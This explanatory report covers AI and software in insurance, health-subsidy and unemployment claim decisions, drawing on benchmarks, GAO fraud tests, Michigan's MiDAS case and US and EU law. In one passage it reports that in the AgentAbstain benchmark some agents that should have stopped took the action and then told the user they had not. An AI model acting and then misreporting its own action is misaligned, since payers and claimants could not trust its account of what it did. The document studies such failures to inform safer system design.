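*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) gave nine models office tasks with facts withheld and a simulated user who could supply them. On the easier tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for an average of 1.0 facts when one was missing, 2.1 when two were and 3.1 when three were. The older GPT-5.5 asked for 0.3, 1.0 and 1.6. With one fact missing, GPT-5.5 completed 52% of the tasks, but in half of those it had not obtained the information it needed.

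On the harder tasks, which involved databases and several files, all nine models, including Astra, asked almost no questions. A thick claim file is more like those tasks than the easy ones.

Demir's experiment addresses the objection to the Colorado prompt, because the models were explicitly allowed to choose "none of these". Six language models read passages from US court opinions and had to pick the legal point for which the court was citing another case. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, the right point was not on the list, but the models still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, which a payer processing millions of claims might well choose.

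Demir also tested a system that accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second, much cheaper model agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. But the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

A model's skill at a task is a poor guide to whether it will stop when it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version that an AI agent should carry out and one that it should decline or query. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models that completed the first version were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then told the user that it had not. A payer therefore has to build the block into its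 payment software, because a model's statement that it has deferred doesn't prove that no payment or denial went out.

A complete file doesn't guarantee the right decision either. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 complete insurance claims, and they got 74% to 80% of the payout decisions right. Accuracy on individual rules reached 95%, but no model got every rule right in more than 37% of cases. With about 23 rules per case, that is close to what chance would produce:

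0.955²³ ≈ 35%

Long checklists therefore carry their own risk, and SPEC depends on them. Ordinary code can take over checking the items that need no judgement, such as deadlines and dollar thresholds.

### Facts that change before the decision

A file can also be complete when the model reads it and out of date when the model decides. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested this with insurance claims in a simulated workplace. An agent read the policy and opened the approval form, at which point the software changed the policy's payment limit without announcing it. The correct amount was:

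approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

In a hypothetical case, a $3,000 claim has a $500 deductible and a limit that rises from $2,000 to $2,800. Applying the old limit would pay $2,000, but the correct payment is $2,500, the claim minus the deductible. Using the new limit as the payment would overpay by $300.

Each model processed ten claims twice, once without a reminder and once with the current policy shown again just before approval. Without the reminder, Claude Sonnet 5 got one claim right and used the old limit in the other nine. With it, the model got nine right. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none right to five. The stronger Claude Opus 5 got all ten right in both conditions because it reread the policy on its own each time.

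The numbers are small, and Sonnet 5's gain was statistically significant in the planned test (p = 0.008) but not after correction for all twelve of the paper's main tests (p = 0.08).

Even a strong model may also need help. The claims task told the agents to use the policy in force at approval, which may have prompted Opus 5 to check it again. In a clinic-booking task without such wording, the location of a session changed midway and Opus 5 failed all 16 runs. It succeeded in two runs when given a reminder with a link to the record, and in 15 when shown the new location. This result did survive the correction. A claims system should therefore fetch every changeable value again just before the decision and show it to the model, since a reminder to check may help very little.

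### Turning a gap into a question

Code outside the model should enforce the deferral. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) describes a fixed rule for financial decisions that defers any case whose information completeness score is below 0.15. The model can't override such a rule, but a single score is the wrong measure for claims. The pay-cut file is fairly full and would probably pass, even though it lacks the most important facts. A better rule would check for each critical fact by name.

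The same paper grades deferrals on whether they give specifics, explain why the gap prevents a decision and state what would resolve it. "More information needed" meets none of these criteria. For the pay cut, a useful deferral would state that the file doesn't show whether other workers took the same cut, that Colorado's guidance makes this relevant to whether the cut was unreasonable, and that the employer can provide the answer.

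Getting a missing answer can still take weeks of messages between the adjudicator, the claimant and the employer. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Colorado of an AI tool that suggests topics and drafts follow-up questions. Staff rated the tool highly, and its results were much better than the fact-finding in historical files. But adjudicators who used it on past claims were no faster than colleagues working without it, and their questions were no better. The tool ran on models that the agency could host itself to protect claimants' data, so a stronger model might do more.

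## Checking that evidence exists before a claim is approved

Asking for a missing document prevents a wrongful approval only if payment is withheld until the document arrives. HealthCare.gov, the US federal health insurance marketplace, often asks for missing documents, but payment sometimes starts before they arrive. The marketplace offers private plans, and the government pays part of the premium directly to the insurer for people who meet income and other conditions. These payments, called advance tax credits, cost nearly $124 billion for 2024 across all marketplaces.

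### Invented applicants with real coverage

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented 20 people and applied for subsidised coverage in their names. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that all four who applied in October 2024 received fully subsidised coverage for November and December, at a combined cost of about $2,350 a month.

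| How the invented person applied | Proof of eligibility the marketplace requested | What GAO sent |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov | Income, citizenship | Nothing |
| HealthCare.gov | None | Nothing |
| Broker listed on HealthCare.gov | Social Security number, income, citizenship | A forged citizenship document, which the marketplace accepted |
| Broker found through an advertisement | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Nothing, but the marketplace reported that it had verified income from documents |

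The two website applicants failed an online identity check, which draws its questions from a person's credit report. The marketplace let them continue after GAO sent forged identity papers. The two who used brokers gave Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The brokers' software flagged the numbers, so the brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre, which helped them submit the applications anyway. Nobody asked these two applicants for proof of identity.

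The marketplace compares applications with tax and Social Security records and requests documents when an application doesn't match them. But coverage started before the documents were due, and for these late applications the deadlines fell in the next year, after the coverage had ended.

For 2025, GAO applied for coverage in all 20 names. It dropped one application when the broker stopped responding, and the marketplace approved the other 19. The marketplace later cancelled one person's coverage because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship. The other 18 were still covered in September 2025, at a cost of over $10,000 a month.

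Twenty hand-made applications can't show how common this kind of fraud is. GAO's preliminary analysis of real enrollments found one Social Security number used on more than 125 policies in 2023, which together added up to over 71 years of coverage. About 29,000 numbers, or 0.21% of those used to receive the credit, had more than 365 days of coverage that year. Identity theft can cause this, but so can typing errors. Officials told GAO that the marketplace accepts a number already in use so that its real owner can still enroll.

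A later check requires enrollees to settle the credit on their tax returns, but an invented person never files one. GAO found no sign of settlement for over $21 billion of the 2023 credits, about 32% of the amount paid for enrollees who had given a Social Security number. Some of that money went to eligible people who didn't file, so the total is not an estimate of fraud.

Blocking every application with a mismatch would hurt honest applicants. Suppose the home care aide from the earlier examples applied for a marketplace plan after her hours were cut. Her last tax return would show higher earnings than she has now, and if that mismatch blocked her application, she could be uninsured while she looked for pay stubs. A payer could reasonably approve her provisionally, set a deadline for proof of income well before the coverage ends, and stop paying if nothing arrives. But if a Social Security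 number has never been issued to anyone, the payer has no evidence that the applicant exists, so it should validate identity before granting any approval, even a provisional one.

### Checking after approval

In September 2026 the government announced that it had cut 760,000 people from marketplace coverage over fraud and improper enrollment. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026) cites insurance industry sources who say the agency in charge has since reinstated a small number of people whose coverage it should not have cancelled. More reinstatements may follow as people learn at the doctor's office that they are uninsured.

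Supporters call the sweep long overdue. Other policy experts ask how many legitimate enrollees lost coverage because they missed a letter or a phone call. That number is unknown, and the few reinstatements so far are a poor measure of it because people must first notice that they lost coverage. Insurers are now checking another 419,000 sign-ups and must report who doesn't respond. As with Robodebt and Britain's child benefit suspensions, failing to respond may count against someone who never got the message. A check at application would have reached people while they were expecting to hear from the marketplace.

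### Forged receipts and photographs

A document that arrives on time can still be fake. Insurers pay many claims based on photographs, which AI models can now fabricate convincingly, as the law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out. Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* describes a case from the insurer Allianz in which someone took a picture of a van from a company's social media page, added an AI-generated crack to the bumper and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened. Another insurer, Admiral, has seen the same damaged car submitted twice with different number plates, according to autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*.

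Nobody has published a good count of such claims. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 71% in a year. Aviva identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million (Recamara, *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud as AI tools and ghost*). These totals include every kind of suspected fraud, and they can rise because an insurer gets better at detecting it. Aviva's figures come from its own analysis of its claims (Aviva, 2026). According to Insurance Times, Aviva also reports a growing number of claims backed by AI-generated images and altered documents, particularly in motor insurance.

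Inspecting claim photos more closely doesn't help much. The consultancy Milliman found that even experienced professionals did no better than chance at spotting AI-altered photos of vehicle damage. Off-the-shelf detection tools had mixed results, and fraudsters can easily get around metadata checks.

Relying on such judgements would also harm honest claimants. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 200 of 10,000 damage photos are fake and reviewers flag half of all the photos at random. They would catch about 100 fakes and accuse about 4,900 people whose photos are real.

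Evidence that the claimant doesn't control is more useful. An insurer can inspect the van, or ask the garage about the invoice using contact details it found itself. It can also compare a new photo with those from earlier claims, which might catch the car with two number plates. These checks test whether the damage or repair happened, so they work however good the forgery is.

### A statement about a document is not the document

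A claim file needs to record the provenance of each fact (where it came from), because the same words can come from a claimant, a document or someone who has checked the document.

| What the payer has | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A claimant's statement that she has a receipt | That she made the statement |
| An image of a receipt | That she sent a file, which may be genuine, altered or invented |
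| The shop's confirmation of the sale | That the shop has a matching record |
| A field marked "verified" | Nothing, unless it links to the evidence and records who checked it |

GAO's fourth applicant shows why the last row matters. The marketplace reported that it had verified her income from documents, although she had sent none. Requiring a link to a stored document before the software could set that status would have prevented the error in this form.

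Brokers' consent records have a similar weakness. Brokers need a consumer's permission before they enroll her or change her plan, but they generally just attest that they have it, sometimes by ticking a box. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) found that the federal marketplace doesn't verify this permission beforehand. The marketplace requires a three-way call with the consumer for some changes, but the call centre confirms her identity with details such as her name, address and date of birth, and people have posed as consumers. Confirmed complaints about unauthorised enrollments and plan switches more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

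California, Georgia and New Mexico run their own marketplaces and use one-time passcodes, which a consumer receives and gives to a broker to authorise them. California also accepts a three-way call. Officials from two of these states and five outside organisations told GAO that unauthorised changes were not a significant issue in state marketplaces. This is only their impression, but a passcode is clearly better evidence than a ticked box. The passcode still has to reach the right person, and GAO found the same phone number or email address on many consumers' federal applications. Some of these contact details appeared to belong to brokers. The federal health department says it is preparing to require a similar confirmation.

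Language models can also treat a claimant's statement as verified fact. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 130 insurance, refund, banking and university requests. Each lacked exactly one required item, such as proof of ownership, and the verified records listed that item as absent, so the correct decision was always to deny the request. The models also saw a customer's note, clearly labelled as unverified.

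Four smaller models approved more often when the note contained a statement that would have filled the gap if true than when it contained nothing relevant. With reasoning off, their wrongful approvals rose by 6 to 22 percentage points. Turning reasoning on reduced the effect for all of them except Seed-2.0-Mini. Some of the study's other tests produced much larger increases. Appeals to emotion and arguments that added no facts made little difference.

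GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model, approved none of the requests in any test. The researchers ran it only once per case and had also used it to help select the cases. Still, the result suggests a payer can avoid much of this problem by choosing a stronger model.

An instruction to treat everything the customer writes as unverified helped most of the smaller models. In one set of tests, it cut wrongful approvals to 5.2% or less for three of the four, but Seed still wrongly approved 41% or more. The instruction was less reliable elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of those three, approved 45% of requests in another test with reasoning off. The instruction also lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate for requests whose records confirmed the required item, from 86% to 77% with reasoning off.

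Yao and colleagues advise payers to verify new evidence in a separate process before it enters the trusted record. This would also protect honest claimants, because the model could rely on the record without judging a customer's message. The records in this study already marked the required item as absent, so a fixed rule in ordinary code could have blocked all 130 approvals without using a model. The models had to approve or deny, but a payer could defer the decision and ask for the missing item.

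### The decision-basis contract

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, combine fixed rules, a language model and a check on the model's evidence. Their "contract" is a specification of what the file must contain before the system can call a medical bill supported. SPEC, the checklist method for unemployment claims, leaves the decision to a chain of models, whereas here ordinary code derives the result. It works as follows:

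1. The program finds the edition of the fee schedule that applied on the treatment date. Unless it finds exactly one, it returns "not evaluable" and never calls the model.
2. It applies the fixed rules. It checks that each billed code exists, that the total units under each code stay within the maximum, and that no two codes on the bill exclude each other.
3. For each item with a known code, the model reads the clinic's notes and the rule for that code. It answers that the notes support the item, contradict it or lack a required detail. For "supported" or "contradicted" it must quote the notes word for word, and for a missing detail it must name the detail.
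4. The program searches the notes for each quotation. If the model answered "supported" or "contradicted" and none of its quotations appears there, this evidence gate replaces the answer with "incomplete". An item is also incomplete if the model returns no usable answer.
5. The program derives the result for the whole bill. A broken rule or a contradiction makes it "not supported". Failing that, an unknown code or an incomplete item makes it "not evaluable", and a missing detail makes it "insufficient documentation".

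If Q(i) is the set of quotations for item i that appear in the notes, then:

bill supported = all fixed rules pass, and for every item i the answer is "supported" and Q(i) is not empty

One of the study's test bills, dated 7 July 2025, has two items. The clinic billed an intravenous infusion of up to 30 minutes and a blood draw. Its notes record that an intravenous infusion took place and that staff drew blood from a vein, but they don't give the length of the infusion. The 2025 edition of the fee schedule applies, and the correct path through the contract is:

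| Check | Infusion of up to 30 minutes | Blood draw |
|---|---|---|
| Units billed and maximum | 1, maximum 2 | 1, maximum 3 |
| Excluded code on the same bill | None | None |
| Details the notes must contain | Given into a vein, lasted up to 30 minutes | Sample was blood, taken from a vein |
| Model's answer | Missing detail: duration | Supported, with a quotation about the blood draw |

The result is "insufficient documentation", even though the bill breaks no fixed rule and half of it is fully documented. The payer should ask the clinic for a record of the infusion's length. If it took 20 minutes, the program can approve the item. If it took 45, the clinic used the wrong code, because the schedule has a separate code for longer infusions.

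### Mixed results on 36 bills

Hölter and colleagues tested the contract on 36 short invented cases with four open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. For comparison, they also gave each model the whole case and fee schedule at once and let it decide alone. Nine of the bills deserved approval, and a "supported" result for any of the other 27 is a false acceptance.

| Model | Correct results, model alone | Correct results, contract | False acceptances, model alone | False acceptances, contract |
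|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| qwen3:14b | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| qwen3:4b | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

With the contract, false acceptances across the four models fell from 16 to six. The largest drop was nine, for medgemma:27b, which had approved about half of the bills it should have stopped. False acceptances fell by two for qwen3:14b but rose by one for qwen3:4b. Overall accuracy fell for two models. For gemma4:31b, which made only one mistake without the contract, the contract added seven errors and prevented no false acceptances.

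The evidence gate blocked 21 of the models' answers across runs with and without the lists of required details, and 19 of those answers were correct. In one case, the notes stated that an examination had not taken place, and gemma4:31b correctly answered that they contradicted the bill. It gave no quotation, so the program returned "not evaluable" instead of "not supported". The bill would have gone unpaid either way, but a person would now have to review it. A payer could reduce the number of these reviews by asking the model once more for a quotation before rejecting its answer.

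Listing the required details helped more consistently. Fourteen of the billed items lacked a required detail. The four models together detected this in 29 of 56 attempts when given only the description of each service, and in 44 of 56 when also given the list. All four detected more of these omissions with the list, but gemma4:31b and qwen3:4b got more whole bills right without it.

Using code to derive the final result also prevented an inconsistency. One bill used the code "I1", which isn't in the schedule. Used alone, qwen3:14b marked that item as having no applicable rule but still marked the whole bill as supported. Under the contract, a bill with an unknown code can't be marked as supported.

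These figures come from one run per model. An AI model drafted both the cases and the correct answers, and two of the researchers edited them together, with no independent check. The fee schedule had 14 codes in each of two editions, so a model could read all of it at once. A real schedule is far longer, which might make separate fixed rules more valuable, but the study didn't test that.

The contract is also stricter about approvals than about rejections. If the model finds one contradiction and supplies any matching quotation, the whole bill is marked "not supported", even if another item is incomplete. If a payer automatically denied bills with this result, its system would fail closed only for approvals.

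### What a quotation can and cannot prove

A matching quotation proves that the model did not invent those words and gives a reviewer a place to start reading, but it doesn't prove that the words support the conclusion. In this system, even a single matching letter or digit passes the check.

In the infusion case, a model could wrongly answer "supported" and quote the sentence recording that an infusion took place. The quotation is real, so the evidence gate would accept it, and the payer would approve an infusion of unknown length. Negation can cause the same problem. Another test case includes an explicit statement that a venous blood draw did not take place. A model could quote only the words for "venous blood draw" to support a bill for one.

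Quoted numbers need their labels for the same reason. When the language model in the earlier example mistook $9,800 for the aide's monthly income, it could have quoted "9,800" correctly from her pay stub. The quotation would have exposed the mistake only if it had included the words "year to date".

A payer can tighten the check by requiring a separate quotation for each required detail, either as a full sentence or as a figure with its label. The infusion would then need a quotation for its duration, and the notes contain none. Code can also test some of these quotations, for instance by checking that the duration quotation includes a number no greater than 30. A second reader may still need to judge whether a sentence supports the bill.

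These checks can't detect a false record. If the clinic recorded a 20-minute infusion that never took place, the model would quote the record accurately and the claim would pass every check. The payer would need evidence outside the notes, such as the patient's account or the clinic's record of the drugs it used that day.

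## Deciding which outcomes may be issued without a person

After checking the evidence, a payer still has to decide whether software may issue the outcome or a person must. Michigan's unemployment agency let software issue its most serious outcome, a finding of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued these findings, added penalties and started collecting the money, often before any employee had looked at the case.

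### How MiDAS found fraud

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes the process:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with claimants' records. If they disagreed, it opened a case.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had ten days to answer online, or 14 by post.
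3. If she did not answer in time, the software recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. Certain answers had the same result, even if she also said that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment, then had her tax refunds seized. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

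Fraud requires intent, which the software could not establish, and it treated a failure to answer the agency's questionnaire as proof. The questionnaire did not tell claimants what the agency suspected, or that ignoring it would lead to a finding of fraud. A consulting firm had advised the agency to make the form clearer on such points. The firm also wanted the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, but it recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed.

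Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, after her former employer said she had quit voluntarily, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer, and in May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She later admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. That explains why she did not answer, but it is weak evidence of whether she meant to deceive anyone in 2013.

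The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The settlement covers only about 3,200 of the tens of thousands of people MiDAS accused. The state's supreme court had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*).

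### What the state's own review found

The agency later re-examined the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results, and the Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier count.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early count of computer-decided cases, January 2017 | 22,427 | 93% |
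| All computer-decided cases, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases that the computer opened and an investigator also handled | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the final review | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% error rate covers only the cases that the agency happened to review first, though people often quote it as the rate for the whole system, as Carr does in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. If all of those cases are among the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, and the overall rate is 85%.

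Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. In most reversals, the claimant had received benefits she was not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the agency was wrong about the fraud and the penalty but right that it had overpaid her.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented some errors, but it does not measure how many, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Investigators may have received the cases with the strongest signs of fraud, which a later reviewer would have upheld more often anyway. A controlled comparison would have assigned similar cases to the two routes at random.

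Even with an investigator involved, 44% is a terrible result. This is partly because staff could make a finding by following the same decision rules as the software, and partly because of the evidence. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. An investigator who has to accept the average will repeat the error. Adding a person helps only if that person can look for other evidence and reach a different conclusion.

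### A rule for sending cases to a person

Human review costs money and makes claimants wait, so few payers can afford it for every case. A simple rule compares the loss that a review would prevent, on average, with the cost of the review. The payer sends a case to a person when:

p × L × r > c

Here p is the chance that the software's decision is wrong, L is the loss if the wrong decision goes out, r is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c is the cost of the review. Rearranging gives the chance of error above which a review is worthwhile:

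p > c ÷ (L × r)

Suppose a review costs $20 and a reviewer catches half the errors (both figures are invented). For a $2,000 loss, the threshold is 20 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5), or 2%. For a $200 loss, it is 20%. The table also covers a loss the size of Cahoo's penalty and a much weaker reviewer.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Threshold if the reviewer catches 50% of errors | Threshold if the reviewer catches 5% |
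|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20% | Never worth reviewing |
| $2,000 | 2% | 20% |
| $28,380 | 0.14% | 1.4% |

MiDAS was nowhere near these thresholds. If its fraud findings were wrong 85% of the time, a $20 review of a case like Cahoo's would have prevented an average loss of about $12,000:

0.85 × $28,380 × 0.5 ≈ $12,062

The right-hand column shows why the quality of the review matters as much as having one. A payer that has its reviewers follow the software's logic may be spending $20 a case for almost no benefit.

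Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, which the simple rule ignores. Let f be the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision and M the loss when that happens. The rule becomes:

(p × L × r) − ((1 − p) × f × M) > c

If the loss is $2,000 either way and a reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions, the threshold rises from 2% to about 3.9%. Most of the software's decisions may be right, so even a low rate of wrong reversals can add many errors.

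### Can a payer know the chance of error?

Nobody can observe p for a single case in advance. A payer can estimate it for a group of similar cases through evidence sampling, but the estimate depends on how the payer defines the group. The invented system from the start was wrong for 2% of all claimants and 50% of those with two employers. With a $2,000 loss, the 2% average is exactly at the threshold, so a payer that looked only at the average might review nobody. If the payer split the group, a person would review every claimant with two employers and none of the others.

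An estimate also goes out of date when the process changes. Eligible parents made up a much larger share of HMRC's child benefit suspensions in the full rollout than in the pilot, so a routing rule that used the pilot's figure would have been badly wrong a year later.

A payer that doesn't yet know p should assume it is above the threshold and have a person review every adverse decision, then relax this as evidence comes in. If a random sample of n decisions contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. An error-free sample of 150 would therefore support a rate under 2%. For a penalty the size of Cahoo's, the payer would need an error-free sample of about 2,100. A much smaller sample is enough to detect a very high error rate. At an 85% error rate, about 17 of 20 randomly sampled fraud findings would have been wrong, and Michigan could have checked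 that many in the first month.

### Does lost care or food have a price?

The loss, L, is harder to estimate than the chance of error, partly because the payer bears the cost of the review while the claimant bears most of the loss. A payer that counts only its own money will include just the refunds and legal bills it expects. In Michigan, the agency also received income from penalties. MIRS News Service reports that its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. A wrongful finding of fraud could therefore look like a gain in the agency's budget. Unless L includes the claimant's loss, the rule will select the wrong cases for review.

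Some of that loss has no market price. If an insurer wrongly refuses a scan and pays for it three months later, the money doesn't undo the delay. If a family goes without food assistance in March, a back payment in June comes too late to buy the food it needed then. One response is to exclude such decisions from the formula and require a person whatever the cost.

The counterargument is that staff time is limited, so declining to name a price only hides it. Suppose an agency issues denials with a 1% error rate and no review, and reviews would cost $20 and catch half of the errors. It is behaving as if each wrongful denial did less than $4,000 of harm:

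$20 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $4,000

That number is worth publishing because it is easier to argue about whether a month without insulin does $4,000 of harm than about whether a review process is "proportionate".

Both positions have some force. The formula is probably safest when used to add reviews, not to remove them where a wrong decision could leave someone without treatment, food or a home. A person should also decide fraud findings, whatever the formula's result, because intent depends on what someone knew and meant, which wage records don't contain.

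### Automatic approval with human denial

A common design lets software approve claims and leaves denials to people. Several US states have written this design into law. Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) explains that health plans in Washington State may use AI to approve treatment requests under certain conditions, but a licensed provider must review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary.

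The routing rule often supports this split. In an invented example, a patient asks for a $200 prescription. The insurer loses $200 if the software wrongly approves it, but a wrong denial might put the patient in hospital at a cost of $10,000. If a review costs $20 and catches half of the errors, the insurer should review an approval only when the chance of error exceeds 20%, but a denial when it exceeds 0.4%.

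Critics object that the design invites wrongful approvals. Fraudsters can learn which claims pass and submit more of them, so the chance of error rises after launch. The payer may be slow to notice, because honest claimants appeal wrongful denials but hardly anyone complains about being paid. Most of the fictitious applicants GAO created got subsidised health coverage, which shows that false applications can succeed when approval comes before evidence.

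Michigan also shows how expensive wrongful approvals can be. Bridge Michigan reports that the same unemployment agency paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the pandemic. A later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes. The report doesn't attribute these payments to automatic approval, so they illustrate the possible losses but aren't evidence of a flaw in this design.

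Having a person review every approval would be costly. If 1% of automatic $200 approvals are wrong, a $20 review that catches half of the errors prevents an average loss of only $1. But if 500 such claims list the same bank account, $100,000 is at stake, and a single $20 review of the account, with the same 50% catch rate, is worthwhile even if the chance of fraud is only 0.04%. The payer should therefore make approval depend on the evidence gates described earlier, and cap the total that software can pay to one person or account before someone reviews the payments.

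A rule that covers only "denials" can also be evaded, because an insurer could leave a request pending, or approve a cheaper treatment than the doctor asked for, and say that it had denied nothing. California's law covers this by barring AI tools from denying, delaying or altering care, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). A builder should treat anything less than the claimant asked for as adverse. Reclaiming money after an automatic approval should also count as adverse, because the claimant may already have spent it.

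One way to divide the outcomes is this:

| Outcome | Who issues it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in full | Software | The evidence gates have passed and the total is under the cap |
| Request for a missing fact | Software | Existing payments continue while the claimant answers |
| Denial on a plain fact, such as a duplicate bill | Software, where the law allows it | The loss is small, the error rate is known and the claimant can answer first |
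| Any other denial, reduction or suspension | Person | The reviewer can seek more evidence and change the outcome |
| Demand for repayment | Person | The file proves the overpayment for each period |
| Finding of fraud | Person | The file has evidence of intent other than silence |

The third row is the most debatable. A program can recognise a duplicate bill more reliably than a tired employee, and sending thousands of these bills to staff would delay the cases that need thought. But an apparent duplicate may be a second treatment on the same day, so the claimant or clinic needs a chance to respond before the denial goes out.

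### US law on unemployment and health claims

The federal rules for unemployment insurance are the strictest on fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), which the department still lists as active, requires agency staff to make every finding of fraud because staff must judge credibility and intent. Before a state declares any overpayment, its staff must independently verify a database match, tell the claimant about it and give her a chance to respond. The state must keep paying her on time until it makes an official decision.

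The letter also lets a state conclude less from a claimant's silence than MiDAS did. If a claimant ignores a justified request to report to the agency, the state may treat her as ineligible for failing to report until she complies, but it can't treat the missing reply as fraud without an investigation. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) added a state rule that an agency employee or agent must "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional, and that a discrepancy found by a computer is not enough.

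The rules for health insurance depend on the type of plan. The table draws on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) and KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

| Rules | Decisions that need a person | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, since June 2026 | Denials of prior authorization on medical necessity | A licensed clinician reviews the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances |
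| Iowa, since July 2026 | Denials and downgrades of prior authorization on medical necessity | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the decision, and the organisation explains it in writing |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Denials based wholly or partly on medical necessity | A clinician competent in the specific issues reviews and approves the denial |
| Georgia, from January 2027 | Adverse determinations | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI may not override that judgement |
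| Utah, from January 2027 | Adverse prior authorization decisions on clinical grounds | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgement |
| Medicare Advantage, private plans for older and disabled people | Denials based on medical necessity | A health care professional reviews the denial, and any algorithm has to consider the patient's circumstances |
| Medicaid managed care | Any denial of services | An individual with appropriate expertise makes the decision |

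Washington's law is unusually specific about the evidence the reviewer must consider, which makes compliance easier to audit. Colorado requires "review and approval", which could mean spending an hour on the file or just clicking a button. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in batches, which shows that a signature can involve very little review.

State laws also leave many patients unprotected. States generally can't regulate self-insured employer plans, where the employer pays the claims itself, and KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Federal law entitles these workers to a "full and fair" review, but no guidance explains what that means when an insurer uses AI. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, though the pledge is voluntary. State laws also mostly concern medical necessity,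 so they may not apply when an insurer denies a claim because the plan excludes the treatment.

The wording of these laws creates another gap, because a law that restricts "artificial intelligence" may not cover software that applies fixed rules. The federal court, for example, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Utah avoids this problem by forbidding reviewers to rely solely on recommendations from any other source, and Illinois does so by referring to an "algorithmic automated process".

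Some of these state laws may not survive. The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge some of them in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state law by itself.

### The European Union, Britain and Australia

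The EU's main rule is Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, which applies to any kind of software. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a welfare benefit would normally count. Exceptions apply if a contract makes the automation necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can still give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which many insurance claims contain.

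Under European regulators' guidance, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. By that standard, having an employee routinely apply the software's answer does not exempt a decision from Article 22.

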